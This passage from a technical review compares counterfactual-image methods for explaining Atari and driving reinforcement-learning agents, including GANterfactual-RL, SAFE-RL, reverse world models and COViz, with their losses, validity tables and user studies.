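If some of the draws have no encoded points nearby, the third average is small and the penalty is high. Training lowers the penalty by moving the encoded points until they overlap with the draws. The older variational auto-encoder applies its penalty to each example separately, which makes the codes of different examples overlap and worsens reconstruction. The Wasserstein version constrains only the overall distribution of codes, so the codes of different states can stay apart.

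Filling the gaps in the latent space makes a point between two real states more likely to resemble something the agent's network produces during play, but it doesn't guarantee that every point corresponds to a game position.

### Following one query

In an example from the 2019 paper, the agent moves right in a Space Invaders frame, and the foil, or alternative action, is shooting. Generating the changed image then takes five steps.

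1. The agent's first layers turn the query state into z, and E_W turns z into a starting point with 128 numbers. Separately, E turns the frame into the 16 numbers E(s), which stay fixed from here on.
2. Gradient descent moves the starting point in small steps. At each step it calculates which direction lowers the objective fastest and moves a little that way. The objective favours points where the agent is likely to shoot and that are still close to the start.
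3. D_W turns the final point, z_w*, back into 256 numbers of the kind that the agent's last layer expects.
4. That layer turns them into a new list of action probabilities, in which shooting should now come first.
5. G draws the counterfactual state from E(s) and the new probabilities.

The objective in the second step is Equation 6 of the 2021 paper:

minimise over z_w: ‖z_w − E_W(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_W(z_w), a′)).

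The first term of Equation 6 is the squared distance from the starting point. The second is close to 0 when the probability of the counterfactual action a′ is close to 0, and falls without limit as that probability approaches 1. The equation is a relaxed form of a stricter problem, which minimises only the distance and requires a′ to be the most probable action. Unlike the similar objective of Wachter and colleagues, it has no weight that can be raised until the output is close enough to the target.

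The log term is almost flat when the agent is sure it won't take a′, but keeps falling as the agent becomes surer that it will. It falls by 2.3 each time the probability of a′ rises from 0 to 90%, from 90% to 99%, and from 99% to 99.9%. The search therefore gains as much from the last increase as from the first, even though the agent's choice switches to a′ during the first.

A toy agent with two actions and a one-dimensional latent space illustrates the consequences. Here x is the distance from the query state, and p is the probability of a′. The log-odds of a′, log(p/(1 − p)), increase linearly with x, by 4 per unit of distance in the first and third cases and by 1 in the second. The last column replaces log(1 − p) with −log p, whose gradient with respect to x is largest when p is small and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1.

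| Starting probability of a′ | Distance at which the action flips | Where Equation 6 settles | Where it settles with −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.50 | 1.99, at 99.7% | 0.67, at 66% |
| 12%, weaker response | 2.00 | 0.06, at 13% | 0.41, at 17% |
| 0.25% | 1.50 | 0.005, at 0.25% | 1.33, at 34% |

In the first case, the search goes four times as far as necessary and ends with a probability list in which one action is nearly certain, which the Wasserstein networks were supposed to avoid. In the other two cases, the search barely moves and the action never changes. Replacing the log term fixes the first problem but only reduces the second, so the objective would still need an adjustable weight. Tolstikhin and colleagues report better results from making the same replacement in the version of their penalty that uses a discriminator.

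How often this matters depends on when the search stops. A search that ends as soon as a′ becomes the most probable action never overshoots, although it can still get stuck near the start. Huber and colleagues later ran the published code on five agents. Generating one image took 0.02 seconds on average for two of them. For the normal Space Invaders agent, it took 6.18 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.7 seconds. The large standard deviation suggests that the number of steps varied widely between states.

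The scale of the latent space also affects the balance between the objective's two terms. In the 2021 version, every z_w has length one, so the encoded states lie on a sphere and are at most 2 apart. If the search stays on the sphere, the first term cannot exceed 4. Raising the probability of a′ from near zero to 98.2% lowers the second term by 4, which would offset even a move to the opposite side of the sphere.

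### What reaches the generator

The search takes place in a 128-dimensional space, but G receives only E(s), which the search doesn't change, and one probability for each action. For Space Invaders, the search therefore affects the image only through six probabilities. Two different end points with the same probabilities would produce the same frame.

In one of the ten ablations in the 2021 paper, Olson and colleagues left out the Wasserstein networks, edited the action probabilities by hand, and passed them to G with E(s). The images were as good as those of the full method, which counts against the argument that hand-set probabilities lead to unrealistic frames. The search is still useful because it offers a principled way to choose the probabilities and to measure how far the agent's internal state would have to move. But for anyone who only wants a realistic picture, much of the method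 seems unnecessary.

The bottleneck also weakens the claim that the change is minimal. Equation 6 minimises a distance inside the agent, and no term compares the generated frame with the query state. The two frames resemble each other because they share E(s), but G's reconstruction is imperfect, so it would return a slightly different frame even with the original probabilities. Differences between the counterfactual state and the query state therefore reflect both the new action and G's reconstruction errors.

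### When the picture is wrong

Some of the generated frames suggest a clear reason for the agent's choice. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, one counterfactual state adds an enemy on the left, and the foil is to turn round and fire. In Q\*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid to colour its squares, a counterfactual state shows a square already coloured, and the foil is to jump to a different square.

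Another Seaquest frame, which Olson and colleagues present as an unrealistic counterfactual, contains two submarines, although the player only ever has one. One possible cause is that E(s) still contains the submarine's old position while the new probabilities fit a submarine somewhere else, so G draws both. The method can also leave out the player's character. It generated the Pac-Man frame without Ms Pac-Man, mentioned earlier as an implausible example. Saulières notes that she is at least partly visible in the frame that Huber and colleagues' method produced from the same state. Her position strongly influences which way the agent turns, so it is the kind of information that E learns to remove, which may explain why she is missing. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody has traced these errors through the networks.

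In 2019, Olson and colleagues described most of the flaws as minor, such as blurring, and thought they had not been a major obstacle for the people in their study. That may be true of blurring, which a viewer recognises as a fault in the picture, as they would a second submarine. A missing bullet is more serious because a viewer can mistake it for an explanation. If the agent dodges left in the query state and the generated frame has no bullet, a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent was avoiding the bullet, but G may simply have failed to draw it.

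### No loss checks the finished image

During training, G receives only E(s) and action probabilities from the same frame. To explain a decision, it has to combine E(s) from the query state with probabilities that the search has changed, and none of the losses covers that combination. The reconstruction loss applies only to matching pairs. The discriminator receives only 16 numbers, and the Wasserstein networks and Equation 6 work entirely in the agent's latent space, so none of them can penalise an unrealistic frame.

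The π in Equation 6 can therefore mislead, because it gives the agent's response to D_W(z_w), an imagined internal state, rather than to G's picture, which is what a person sees. If the agent were shown that picture, its first layers would compute a new z, which could be far from the imagined one and lead to a different action. The picture is a counterfactual state only if the agent chooses a′ when shown it, and the method does not require this. Huber and colleagues later found that the agents took the counterfactual action on only 17% to 28% of the method's images, a result they attribute to this indirect training.

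The model for Equation 6 did include the missing link. Neal, Olson and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, wanted pictures that belonged to none of the classes a classifier knew, so that they could train it to recognise unfamiliar input. They started from a real image x and minimised

‖z − E(x)‖² + log(1 + Σ exp(C(G(z))ᵢ)),

where z is here a point in the generator's latent space and C(G(z))ᵢ is the classifier's score for class i. The classifier reads G(z), the finished picture, so the search gets feedback on what a viewer would see. The second term is also better behaved than the one in Equation 6. It cannot fall below zero, and its pull fades as the scores for the known classes become low.

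Lample and colleagues also applied their adversarial training to the latent space rather than the picture, but they checked the pictures afterwards. They trained a classifier to recognise attributes such as glasses, changed the attributes of held-out images, and chose between versions of their model based on how the classifier labelled the results. People then judged the edited faces. They saw the intended expression in 97% of the pictures with a changed smile, but the intended mouth position (open or closed) in only 66% of those with a changed mouth. The figures for real photographs were 88% and 89%. Even with attributes that anyone can see, removing information from the latent space did not guarantee that the edit would appear in the picture. An agent's action is harder still, because no single visible feature corresponds to it.

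Olson and colleagues would not have needed to train a separate classifier, since they had the agent. One possible fix is to feed each generated frame back to the agent and add a loss that penalises G when the agent doesn't choose a′. But G could learn to add faint speckle that makes the agent choose a′, which would bring back the adversarial examples that the method was meant to avoid. Neal and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the generator fixed during the search, so that the search can only find images the generator can already produce. In Olson and colleagues' method, such a search could vary only the action probabilities, and for some states there might be no setting of them that produces a frame that changes the agent's choice.

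A simpler method would be to run the agent on every finished frame and discard the failures. This requires no new training, but at the rates Huber and colleagues measured, it would throw away roughly three quarters of the images or more.

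## Translating an image from one action to another

GANterfactual-RL, the method of Huber and colleagues, brings the counterfactual action into the training of the picture itself. They sort the agent's recorded frames into groups, one for each action, so that the group for action aᵢ is

Aᵢ = {s : π(s) = aᵢ}.

A network then learns to translate a frame from one group into another, much as earlier computer vision networks turned a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the field behind it. Here, the network should leave unchanged everything in the frame that doesn't affect the agent's choice. To ask why Pac-Man didn't go right, you translate the query state from the "left" group into the "right" group.

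Huber and colleagues use StarGAN, which translates between all pairs of actions with one generator, G(s, a′). A network that only translates between two groups would be impractical, since five actions make twenty ordered pairs. The generator takes a frame and the counterfactual action and returns the changed frame in a single pass, with no search. Training needs only recorded frames and the actions the agent took in them, so the method works without access to the agent's network. Huber and colleagues applied it to agents trained with three learning algorithms.

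### The three losses

StarGAN trains the generator against a discriminator with two outputs. D_src is a score for how real a frame looks, and D_cls is a list of probabilities, one for each action. The adversarial loss uses the score:

L_adv = average D_src(s) − average D_src(G(s, a′)) − λ_gp · average (‖∇D_src(ŝ)‖₂ − 1)².

The discriminator learns to make L_adv large by scoring recorded frames high and generated frames low, and the generator learns to make it small. In the last term, ŝ is a random blend of a recorded frame and a generated one. This term penalises the discriminator when its score changes much faster or slower than one unit per unit of distance. Without this penalty, the score could jump between the two kinds of frame and be flat everywhere else, which would give the generator no direction to improve in.

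Both networks also have a classification loss. The discriminator minimises −log D_cls(a | s) on recorded frames, where a is the action the agent took, so it learns to predict the agent's choices. The generator minimises −log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′)), so it learns to produce frames for which D_cls predicts the counterfactual action a′. The generator's loss is 1.61 when D_cls gives a′ a probability of 20%, and 0.11 at 90%. It falls fastest while a′ is still unlikely, which is where the search in Equation 6 of Olson and colleagues can stall.

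The reconstruction loss translates the frame to the counterfactual action, translates the result back to the original action, and compares it with the frame it started from:

L_rec = average ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁.

Huber and colleagues say that this forces the network to change only the features that matter to the agent's choice. That is too strong, because the loss never compares s with the counterfactual state itself. A generator that mirrored every frame would have a reconstruction loss of zero, since two reflections cancel out. The maze in Ms Pac-Man is symmetrical, so the mirrored frame would look real, and it would often turn a left into a right as well. Yet almost everything in the picture would have moved. (StarGAN's generator is unlikely to learn this, because its layers work mostly on small neighbourhoods of pixels.)

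The reconstruction loss also discourages G from removing objects. If G erases a ghost, the second pass has to redraw it using only the maze without the ghost and the agent's original action. G can lower the loss by moving the ghost or leaving a faint trace where it stood. These traces might explain some of the artefacts that people later complained about.

The generator's total loss is

L_G = L_adv + λ_cls · L_cls + λ_rec · L_rec,

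with λ_cls = 1 and λ_rec = 10. Huber and colleagues kept these weights, and most other settings, from earlier work on photographs of faces. They dropped one step, which was to flip some training images from left to right. A flipped face is still a face, but a flipped Atari frame may be impossible in the game or call for a different action.

### A classifier in place of the agent

The agent never receives a generated frame during training. The generator's loss falls when D_cls predicts the counterfactual action, whether or not the agent would take it, and D_cls only approximates the agent. D_cls takes one colour frame as input, while the agent takes four small grey ones. D_cls also learns only from recorded frames, so nothing in the training corrects it when it misclassifies a generated one. Because D_cls is a neural network, it has its own adversarial examples, so a faint pattern could change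 its prediction without changing the agent's choice.

The approximation does capture real differences between agents. In Space Invaders, the ship sometimes moves in the frames generated for the normal agent. In the published examples for the flawed agent, which cannot see the ship, it stays in place even when the counterfactual action is the opposite of the original.

### Cleaning the recordings

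Huber and colleagues noticed three problems with using an agent's play as training data. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, the agent gets into the same positions in game after game, and it takes some actions far more often than others. They make the agent move at random 20% of the time so that it reaches more varied positions, then leave out the frames with random moves because the agent did not choose those actions. They also delete duplicates and discard frames from the common actions until every action has the same number of frames.

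To test how much cleaning the data helps, Huber and colleagues trained a second generator for one Pac-Man agent on uncleaned recordings. Validity fell from 0.59 to 0.45, and the share of unchanged colour values fell from 0.73 to 0.50. They tested both generators on cleaned data, in which every action is equally common, so the comparison may favour the generator trained on the same mix. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the individual cleaning steps. For Space Invaders, they neither balanced the actions nor removed duplicates within the training data, because they wanted to stay closer to the original experiment. The method reached its highest validity in that game.

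Cleaning can also remove most of the data. Huber and colleagues started with 400,000 states for each agent. After cleaning, two of the Pac-Man agents had more than 230,000 left, but the third had only 40,580. That agent had learned to avoid ghosts and survived about nine times as long as the others. Its counterfactuals had the lowest validity of the three and by far the lowest sparsity, and the shortage of data may be one reason.

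### How often the agent takes the counterfactual action

Huber and colleagues compared their method with that of Olson and colleagues on five agents. Three of the agents play Pac-Man and differ in their training rewards. The blue-ghost agent trained on the normal score, which gives the most points for eating ghosts while they are blue and vulnerable. The power-pill agent got points only for power pills, and the fear-ghost agent got points for every step it survived.

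| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson and colleagues | Sparsity, GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity, Olson and colleagues | Seconds per image, GANterfactual-RL | Seconds per image, Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, blue-ghost | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.011 | 0.085 |
| Pac-Man, power-pill | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.011 | 0.566 |
| Pac-Man, fear-ghost | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
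| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 6.180 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.011 | 0.020 |

GANterfactual-RL does better on every measure. Its validity also looks better when compared with chance. An agent that chose actions at random would take the counterfactual action 20% of the time in Pac-Man, which has five actions, and 17% of the time in Space Invaders, which has six. The images of Olson and colleagues were barely better than chance on this measure.

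But a validity near one half is a serious problem for someone who sees a single image. If the caption says that the power-pill agent would go right in this position, that claim is about as likely to be false as true, and the viewer can't tell which from the image. Showing more images doesn't solve this. If successes are independent, five images will all be valid only 3% of the time for the power-pill agent and 7% for the blue-ghost agent.

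Discarding the images that fail would leave about half of the questions about Pac-Man unanswered. Running the generator again wouldn't help, because it has no random input and returns the same image for the same frame and counterfactual action. The questions that do get an answer may also be the easy ones, where the agent was already close to choosing the other action. An invalid image can still be partly right, for example when it moves the right ghost but not quite far enough, but a viewer can't tell it from an image that changes the wrong thing.

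### Four frames in, one frame out

Part of the shortfall may come from the test rather than the images, because Huber and colleagues give the agent four copies of each generated frame, which removes all motion.

Suppose an agent turns back when a ghost has come closer over the last four frames, and otherwise goes on. If the ghost's distances are 7, 6, 5 and 4, the agent turns back. If we copy the last frame four times, the distances become 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the agent goes on. The test would then count the last frame as a valid counterfactual state, even though nobody has altered it. The opposite error is also possible, because a well-chosen change can fail the test if the agent needed to see something moving.

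A simple control would be to copy the unaltered query frame four times and count how often the agent keeps its original action. The published results don't include this control, so we can't tell whether copying the frame raises or lowers the measured validity.

The limitation would remain even with better testing, because some explanations are about motion. In the example, the agent would also have kept going if the ghost had been moving away, at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive frames. That sequence and the query state have the same last frame, so no single image can show the difference.

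Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) add in *SAFE-RL* that the problem affects training. The recorded action depends on all four frames, but the discriminator receives only the last one. The same last frame can therefore appear in the data with one action when a ghost is approaching and another when it is retreating, and D_cls cannot predict both.

### Saliency maps and the agent in the loss

SAFE-RL, the method of Samadi and colleagues, generates all four grey frames that the agent needs, along with a colour version of the latest one for people to look at. The colour frame has to match the grey ones because the viewer judges the colour frame while the agent evaluates the grey ones. Of the training losses, only the discriminator's score could enforce this match.

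SAFE-RL grew out of a system for still photographs. *SAFE* (Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, 2023) explained a network that looks at a street scene and decides whether a car should stop or go. Its generator received a saliency map, which is a heat map of the pixels that matter most to the network's decision, and was penalised for changes elsewhere. The generated images changed the decision 94% of the time, compared with 56% for StarGAN. StarGAN scored this low even though a photograph has no earlier frames, so missing motion cannot be the only cause of GANterfactual-RL's low scores in Atari games.

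SAFE-RL also takes a saliency map as input, and its generator produces two things, new content C and a mask A with values between 0 and 1. It combines them with the original frames:

s′ = A ⊙ C + (1 − A) ⊙ s,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is near 0, the original pixels stay, so the generator doesn't have to redraw the whole scene. To keep the changes in the salient parts, the training adds a "fuse" loss,

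L_fuse = average ‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁,

where m is the saliency map. Changing a pixel by 100 grey levels costs 10 where its saliency is 0.9, and 90 where it is 0.1. The map therefore limits changes by making some of them expensive, but it doesn't forbid any.

All four frames share one saliency map, which depends only on the query state and so is the same for every counterfactual action. This could steer the generator away from a good explanation. For example, a driving agent may pay little attention to an empty lane, even though a car in that lane might change its decision to overtake. The approach also relies on saliency maps correctly showing what matters, which other researchers dispute.

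The generator must also predict the saliency map of the changed frames. Another loss, L_pred, compares this prediction with a map computed from the agent's response to those frames. In the earlier system, the generator tended to copy the map it had received.

The largest departure from GANterfactual-RL is that the agent replaces D_cls in the classification loss:

L_cls = average of −log π(a′ | s′).

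The generator now learns from the agent's own response to the four generated frames. Samadi and colleagues therefore need the agent's weights and can't explain an agent from recordings alone. Their method also brings back the risk of adversarial examples, and the fuse loss offers little protection because it barely penalizes speckle in salient areas. The published examples do contain visible changes, such as added cars, but a faint pattern around a car may have changed the action instead of the car itself. You could test this by pasting the same car into the original frames and running the agent again.

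### Errors in the printed loss

The total loss for the generator in *SAFE-RL* reads

L_G = −L_adv + λ_cls · L_cls + λ_fuse · L_fuse + λ_pred · L_pred.

The total loss as written can't be the one that produced the results. Samadi and colleagues define the generator's adversarial loss as the negative of the discriminator's average score, so it falls as the generated frames look more real. The total subtracts this loss, so minimising the total would teach the generator to draw frames that look fake. The total also leaves out the reconstruction loss, although they define one and list a weight of 10 for it. The discriminator's formula has a sign error too. It subtracts the penalty on the slope of the score, so minimising the loss would make the penalty larger.

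The reversed sign is probably left over from the earlier paper, *SAFE*, where the adversarial loss is the average score itself and subtracting it is correct. The pseudo-code in *SAFE* also has the right sign for the slope penalty, but it computes the reconstruction loss without adding it to the total, so it is unclear from the two papers whether training used that loss. The front page of the *SAFE-RL* code repository lists the steps for reproducing the results but gives no formula, so anyone rebuilding the method should take the loss from the training code.

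Samadi and colleagues also say that a user of Olson and colleagues' method cannot specify the alternative action, but Equation 6 of Olson and colleagues takes the counterfactual action a′ as an input, so a user can enter any action. The misunderstanding may have come from Olson and colleagues' experiment with people, in which the software picked a′.

### Results by environment

Samadi and colleagues tested the three methods in two simulated driving environments and three Atari games. In each environment, they trained three agents with different learning algorithms, called DQN, PPO and A2C. The table gives validity as a percentage for the three agents in that order. The pixel columns give the range across the agents. (Samadi and colleagues call this share "sparsity", but it counts changed pixels, so lower is better.)

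| Environment | Validity, SAFE-RL | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson and colleagues | Pixels changed, SAFE-RL | Pixels changed, GANterfactual-RL | Pixels changed, Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 100, 100, 99 | 74, 75, 78 | 100, 81, 88 | 49–58% | 59–80% | 89–99% |
| Roundabout | 100, 100, 60 | 82, 73, 28 | training failed | 45–48% | 100% | training failed |
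| Pong | 94, 100, 100 | 66, 85, 68 | 92, 71, 96 | 56–61% | 57–82% | 92–96% |
| Space Invaders | 46, 57, 48 | 30, 35, 34 | 100, 100, 71 | 14–20% | 20–24% | 53–71% |
| Ms Pac-Man | 42, 43, 39 | 37, 41, 25 | 100, 100, 76 | 56–57% | 72–74% | 90–93% |

SAFE-RL beats GANterfactual-RL on both measures for all fifteen agents. Its validity is close to perfect on the motorway and in Pong, but around one half or below in Space Invaders and Ms Pac-Man, even though it trains on the agent's responses. In Ms Pac-Man, it leads GANterfactual-RL by only two points for one agent and five for another. Despite the saliency map, it changes about half of the pixels in every environment except Space Invaders, although many of those changes may be too small to see.

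The results in the column for Olson and colleagues are the strangest. In the tests by Huber and colleagues, their images had the intended effect on 17% to 28% of attempts in Space Invaders and Ms Pac-Man. Here, the figure is 71% to 100% in the same two games. The agents were different, and Samadi and colleagues tuned the sizes of the latent spaces, but they also noticed that the generated frames kept repeating the same scenes. A generator that returned one stock frame for each action, whatever the query state, would score 100% without explaining anything. The method could start to behave this way if the encoder removed too much information from the query state.

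One number for GANterfactual-RL doesn't match the images either. In the roundabout, it supposedly changed every pixel, but by an average of only 0.014 for the DQN agent, compared with 0.892 for SAFE-RL. If that were literally true, many of its images would be adversarial examples. But Samadi and colleagues describe visible faults in those frames, such as faded cars and one that has moved off the road. The figure may be on a different scale from the others.

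Samadi and colleagues also switched off the two losses that involve saliency, using the DQN agent on the motorway.

| Losses in use | Validity | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77% | 78% |
| Prediction of the new saliency map | 95% | 77% |
| Penalty on changes outside the salient area | 81% | 55% |
| Both | 100% | 58% |

The penalty reduces the number of changed pixels, as intended, but most of the gain in validity comes from predicting the new map. Without either loss, validity is only about three points higher than for GANterfactual-RL, even though the classification loss still uses the agent and the generator still draws four frames. This suggests that replacing D_cls with the agent helps less than one might expect. However, this result covers only one agent in the easiest environment, and Samadi and colleagues didn't test that replacement separately.

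SAFE-RL's example images are easier to follow than those of the older methods. In one Pong example, the agent moves its paddle down and the counterfactual action is up. SAFE-RL draws a new ball closer to the paddle, while the method of Olson and colleagues draws two paddles, fades the ball and changes the score from 7–0 to 7–1.

When the DQN agent is accelerating on the motorway, SAFE-RL adds cars in front of it and to its right to make it change to the left lane, or surrounds it with cars to make it slow down. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the agent's policy is rational. But the generator has to produce realistic traffic regardless of what the agent's decisions depend on, so sensible images are weaker evidence of a sensible policy than they seem.

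In a third change to the same scene, SAFE-RL blocks the right lane with a car to make the agent keep its speed. This change is harder to defend. According to Samadi and colleagues, the agent was already at top speed and gave "keep speed" and "accelerate" the same probability. Almost any tiny change should then change the agent's choice, so adding a car is far from minimal. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the agent speeds up because the right lane is free.

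### Diffusion models and driving scenes

For image classifiers, much of the newer work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *FiRe* (2026) reviews how researchers use these models to search for counterfactuals. In one method, DiME, the classifier's gradients steer each step towards the target class. The classifier needs a clean image, but the half-finished image is noisy, so DiME usually has to finish removing the noise before it can compute the gradient. If a picture takes 50 steps and every step requires a complete run to the end, that makes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 passes through the network, compared with one for GANterfactual-RL.

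Another method, ACE, starts with an adversarial example and uses a diffusion model to make the change more meaningful. The diffusion model has learned what real images look like, so it tends to replace speckle with something that could belong in the picture. This would be useful for agents, where speckle has been a problem from the start. But the method still takes a lot of computation, and for an agent that takes four frames as input, the diffusion model would also have to keep the frames consistent.

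Kim and colleagues recently used diffusion for a different purpose. They trained a diffusion model on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. The model draws what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action, not a state in which the agent would choose a different action. The result still shows that a diffusion model trained on recordings can change one thing in a game and preserve the random events around it.

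*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) still used GANterfactual-RL as the generative method in its comparison with RACCER. SAFE-RL's simulated roads are only a partial exception to that study's remark about simple settings, since the cars are coloured rectangles.

Work on real street scenes has mostly explained classifiers that judge a single photograph rather than driving policies. *OCTET* (2023) describes a method with a latent space organised around objects. The user can choose whether to look for explanations that move objects or change their appearance. Samadi and colleagues object that restricting the search in this way can miss a smaller change of another kind, and they consider it an advantage that their saliency map comes from the network rather than the user. But a smaller change isn't always better. Someone who wants to know whether a parked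 van affected the decision learns more from an image in which the van has moved than from one with a smaller change to a traffic light.

The two approaches have similar validity. OCTET reaches 96% and its predecessor STEEX 97%, compared with 94% for SAFE. SAFE's images are much more realistic by a standard measure where lower is better, scoring 28 compared with 55 and 61 for the other two. However, Samadi and colleagues took those two scores from the original papers instead of running the methods themselves, so part of the gap may come from differences in the test.

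## World models and language models as generators

The generators described so far learn one task, which is to change a frame so that a particular agent acts differently. Some agents already contain a model that can generate frames. A world model predicts how the environment will change when the agent takes an action, and an agent that has one can practise on imagined steps and needs fewer real ones. (Researchers use the term for quite different systems. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, warn that a model can generate strikingly realistic video and still be unreliable about what an intervention would do.)

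An ordinary world model estimates p(n | s, a), the probability of each next state n after action a in state s. Given the Pac-Man query state and the action "right", it generates the maze as it would look a moment later, with Pac-Man further to the right. This is a counterfactual outcome, not a counterfactual state, because the policy plays no part in the prediction.

### Running a world model backwards

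*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model that works backwards, from an action to the state in which the agent would have chosen it. The method is meant for users who can't retrain a robot but can change its surroundings. If the robot ignores a pallet because of its colour, a picture of the pallet in the expected colour shows the user what to change.

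The user names the action a′ they wanted the agent to take. The forward model predicts n, the state that a′ would have led to. The reverse world model then estimates p(s | n, a′), the probability that each state s came before n, given that the agent took a′. The explanation is the reverse model's prediction, drawn as an image.

Singh and colleagues built their method on DreamerV3, a widely used agent with a world model. DreamerV3 compresses each image into a latent code, keeps a running summary of what has happened, predicts the next code from that summary, and can decode any code into an image. It learns from stretches of recorded play. To train the reverse model, Singh and colleagues took the same recordings, removed the rewards and end-of-game signals, and reversed the order of the steps. They also shifted the actions by one place, so that each image was paired with the action that had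 led to it. The model then learned to predict the previous image. Both models have 25 million parameters and train alongside the agent.

Singh and colleagues describe the result as a state in which the agent would have chosen a′. But the reverse model learns which states come before n, which isn't the same thing. By Bayes' rule,

p(s | n, a′) ∝ p(n | s, a′) · b(a′ | s) · ρ(s).

Here b(a′ | s) is how often the agent takes action a′ in state s in the recordings, and ρ(s) is how often state s appears in them. The policy affects the reverse model only through these two terms. Suppose two earlier states, A and B, are equally likely to lead to n when the agent goes right. The agent goes right 90% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B. If A and B are equally common in the recordings, the reverse model gives A a probability of 82%. If B is ten times as common, A's probability drops to 31%, and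 the model will usually draw B, where the agent usually doesn't go right. Also, b differs from the finished policy because the recordings include moves from early in training.

A more basic difficulty is that the forward model starts from the query state, ghost included, so its image of Pac-Man going right still contains the ghost. The obvious predecessor of that image is the query state, where the agent did not go right. If every step in a game can be undone, two perfect models would return the original image.

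The method can escape this because its models are imperfect. If an agent never goes right when a ghost is there, the reverse model has no recordings of that case to learn from. It may instead generate the familiar scene in which the agent did go right, without the ghost. Singh and colleagues see this pull towards familiar states as an advantage, since the image reflects what the agent has come to expect. They also concede that the reverse model can be no better than the training it shares with the agent, and that world models tend to lose parts of the environment that don't matter to the policy.

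Nothing in the training keeps the change small either, since no loss compares the generated image with the query state. The two look alike because the image is one step forward and then one step back from the query state. Running the policy on the image would show whether the agent chooses a′, but Singh and colleagues don't report doing this.

### The coffee experiment

The researchers tested whether the images help people. The 70 participants, aged 19 to 73, watched videos of an agent trying to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so that common sense about coffee would be little help. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had tampered with something that made the agent fail or waste time, and the participants had to work out what it was.

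All participants saw the video and four snapshots from it, one from the point where the agent left the best path and three chosen at random. For the 37 people in the explanation group, each snapshot also came with an image from the reverse model, showing what the agent would have expected before the correct action. The researchers, rather than the participants, chose that action. Participants answered by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 (about 6%) chance of being right.

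| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The difference is statistically significant in every scenario. In the hardest scenario, ten of the 37 people with the images found the cause. Only one of the 33 people without them did, which is worse than guessing. The people with the images also reported more satisfaction (p ≈ 0.004), more trust (p ≈ 0.03) and a lower mental workload (p ≈ 0.0001). Both groups took about the same time per scenario, 3.55 minutes with the images and 3.68 without.

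The increase in trust may not be desirable. Both groups watched the same agents fail four times, so better behaviour can't explain it. If participants were rating their trust in the agent rather than in the error report, the images made them trust a failing agent more.

The gain in accuracy is large, but the setting was unusually favourable. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents by training each one in a kitchen where nothing ever moved. The reverse model was therefore trained only on that kitchen, and its images probably showed the original layout. If so, participants only had to spot what had changed, and a recorded training frame with the agent in the same place might have helped just as much. The control group saw no picture of the original kitchen, so the study doesn't show whether the reverse model helped more than any other "before" picture would have.

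The images in this study were probably valid, since the agents performed well in the original kitchen. An agent trained in many different kitchens would be harder to explain, because its reverse model would have learned that objects can be missing and would be less likely to put them back.

Singh and colleagues hope that such images will let people steer an agent by rearranging its surroundings. The participants only had to name the cause of the failure, so it is still unclear whether they could have fixed it.

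### Showing where the other action leads

Other researchers show people the outcome of another action directly, as COViz, the motorway display of Amitai and colleagues, does with the agent's second-best action. The obvious problem is which moments to show. Amitai and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each agent and scored each moment by

importance = |V(end of the actual path) − V(end of the other path)|,

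where V is the agent's own estimate of its future rewards from a state. They first tried choosing moments where the agent rated its best action far above the alternative. But at those moments the agent went straight back to its old course after the forced action, so the two paths looked almost the same.

Two user studies compared COViz with reward decomposition, a bar chart that breaks down an agent's expected return from an action by type of reward. The three agents earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, in different proportions. After watching four clips of an agent, participants judged which of two rewards carried more weight for that agent. In the first study, each of the 115 participants saw only one kind of explanation. In the second, all 49 saw three kinds.

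| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination of COViz and reward bars did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, while the two did not differ significantly from each other. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study doesn't have this problem. The advantage was greatest for an agent with two preferences that are hard to tell apart because it had to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane.

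Amitai and colleagues describe COViz alone and the bars alone as better than random guessing. But a random guess between two rewards is right half the time, so unless the survey offered a third answer, only the combination of COViz and the bars beat chance. This makes sense if viewers need both the path, to see what happened, and the bars, to see why it mattered to the agent's choice.

Participants' preferences did not reliably match what helped them. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, and one participant called it "too confusing". In the first study, the group that saw only clips gave the highest satisfaction ratings and had the lowest score, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

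### Separating the action from luck

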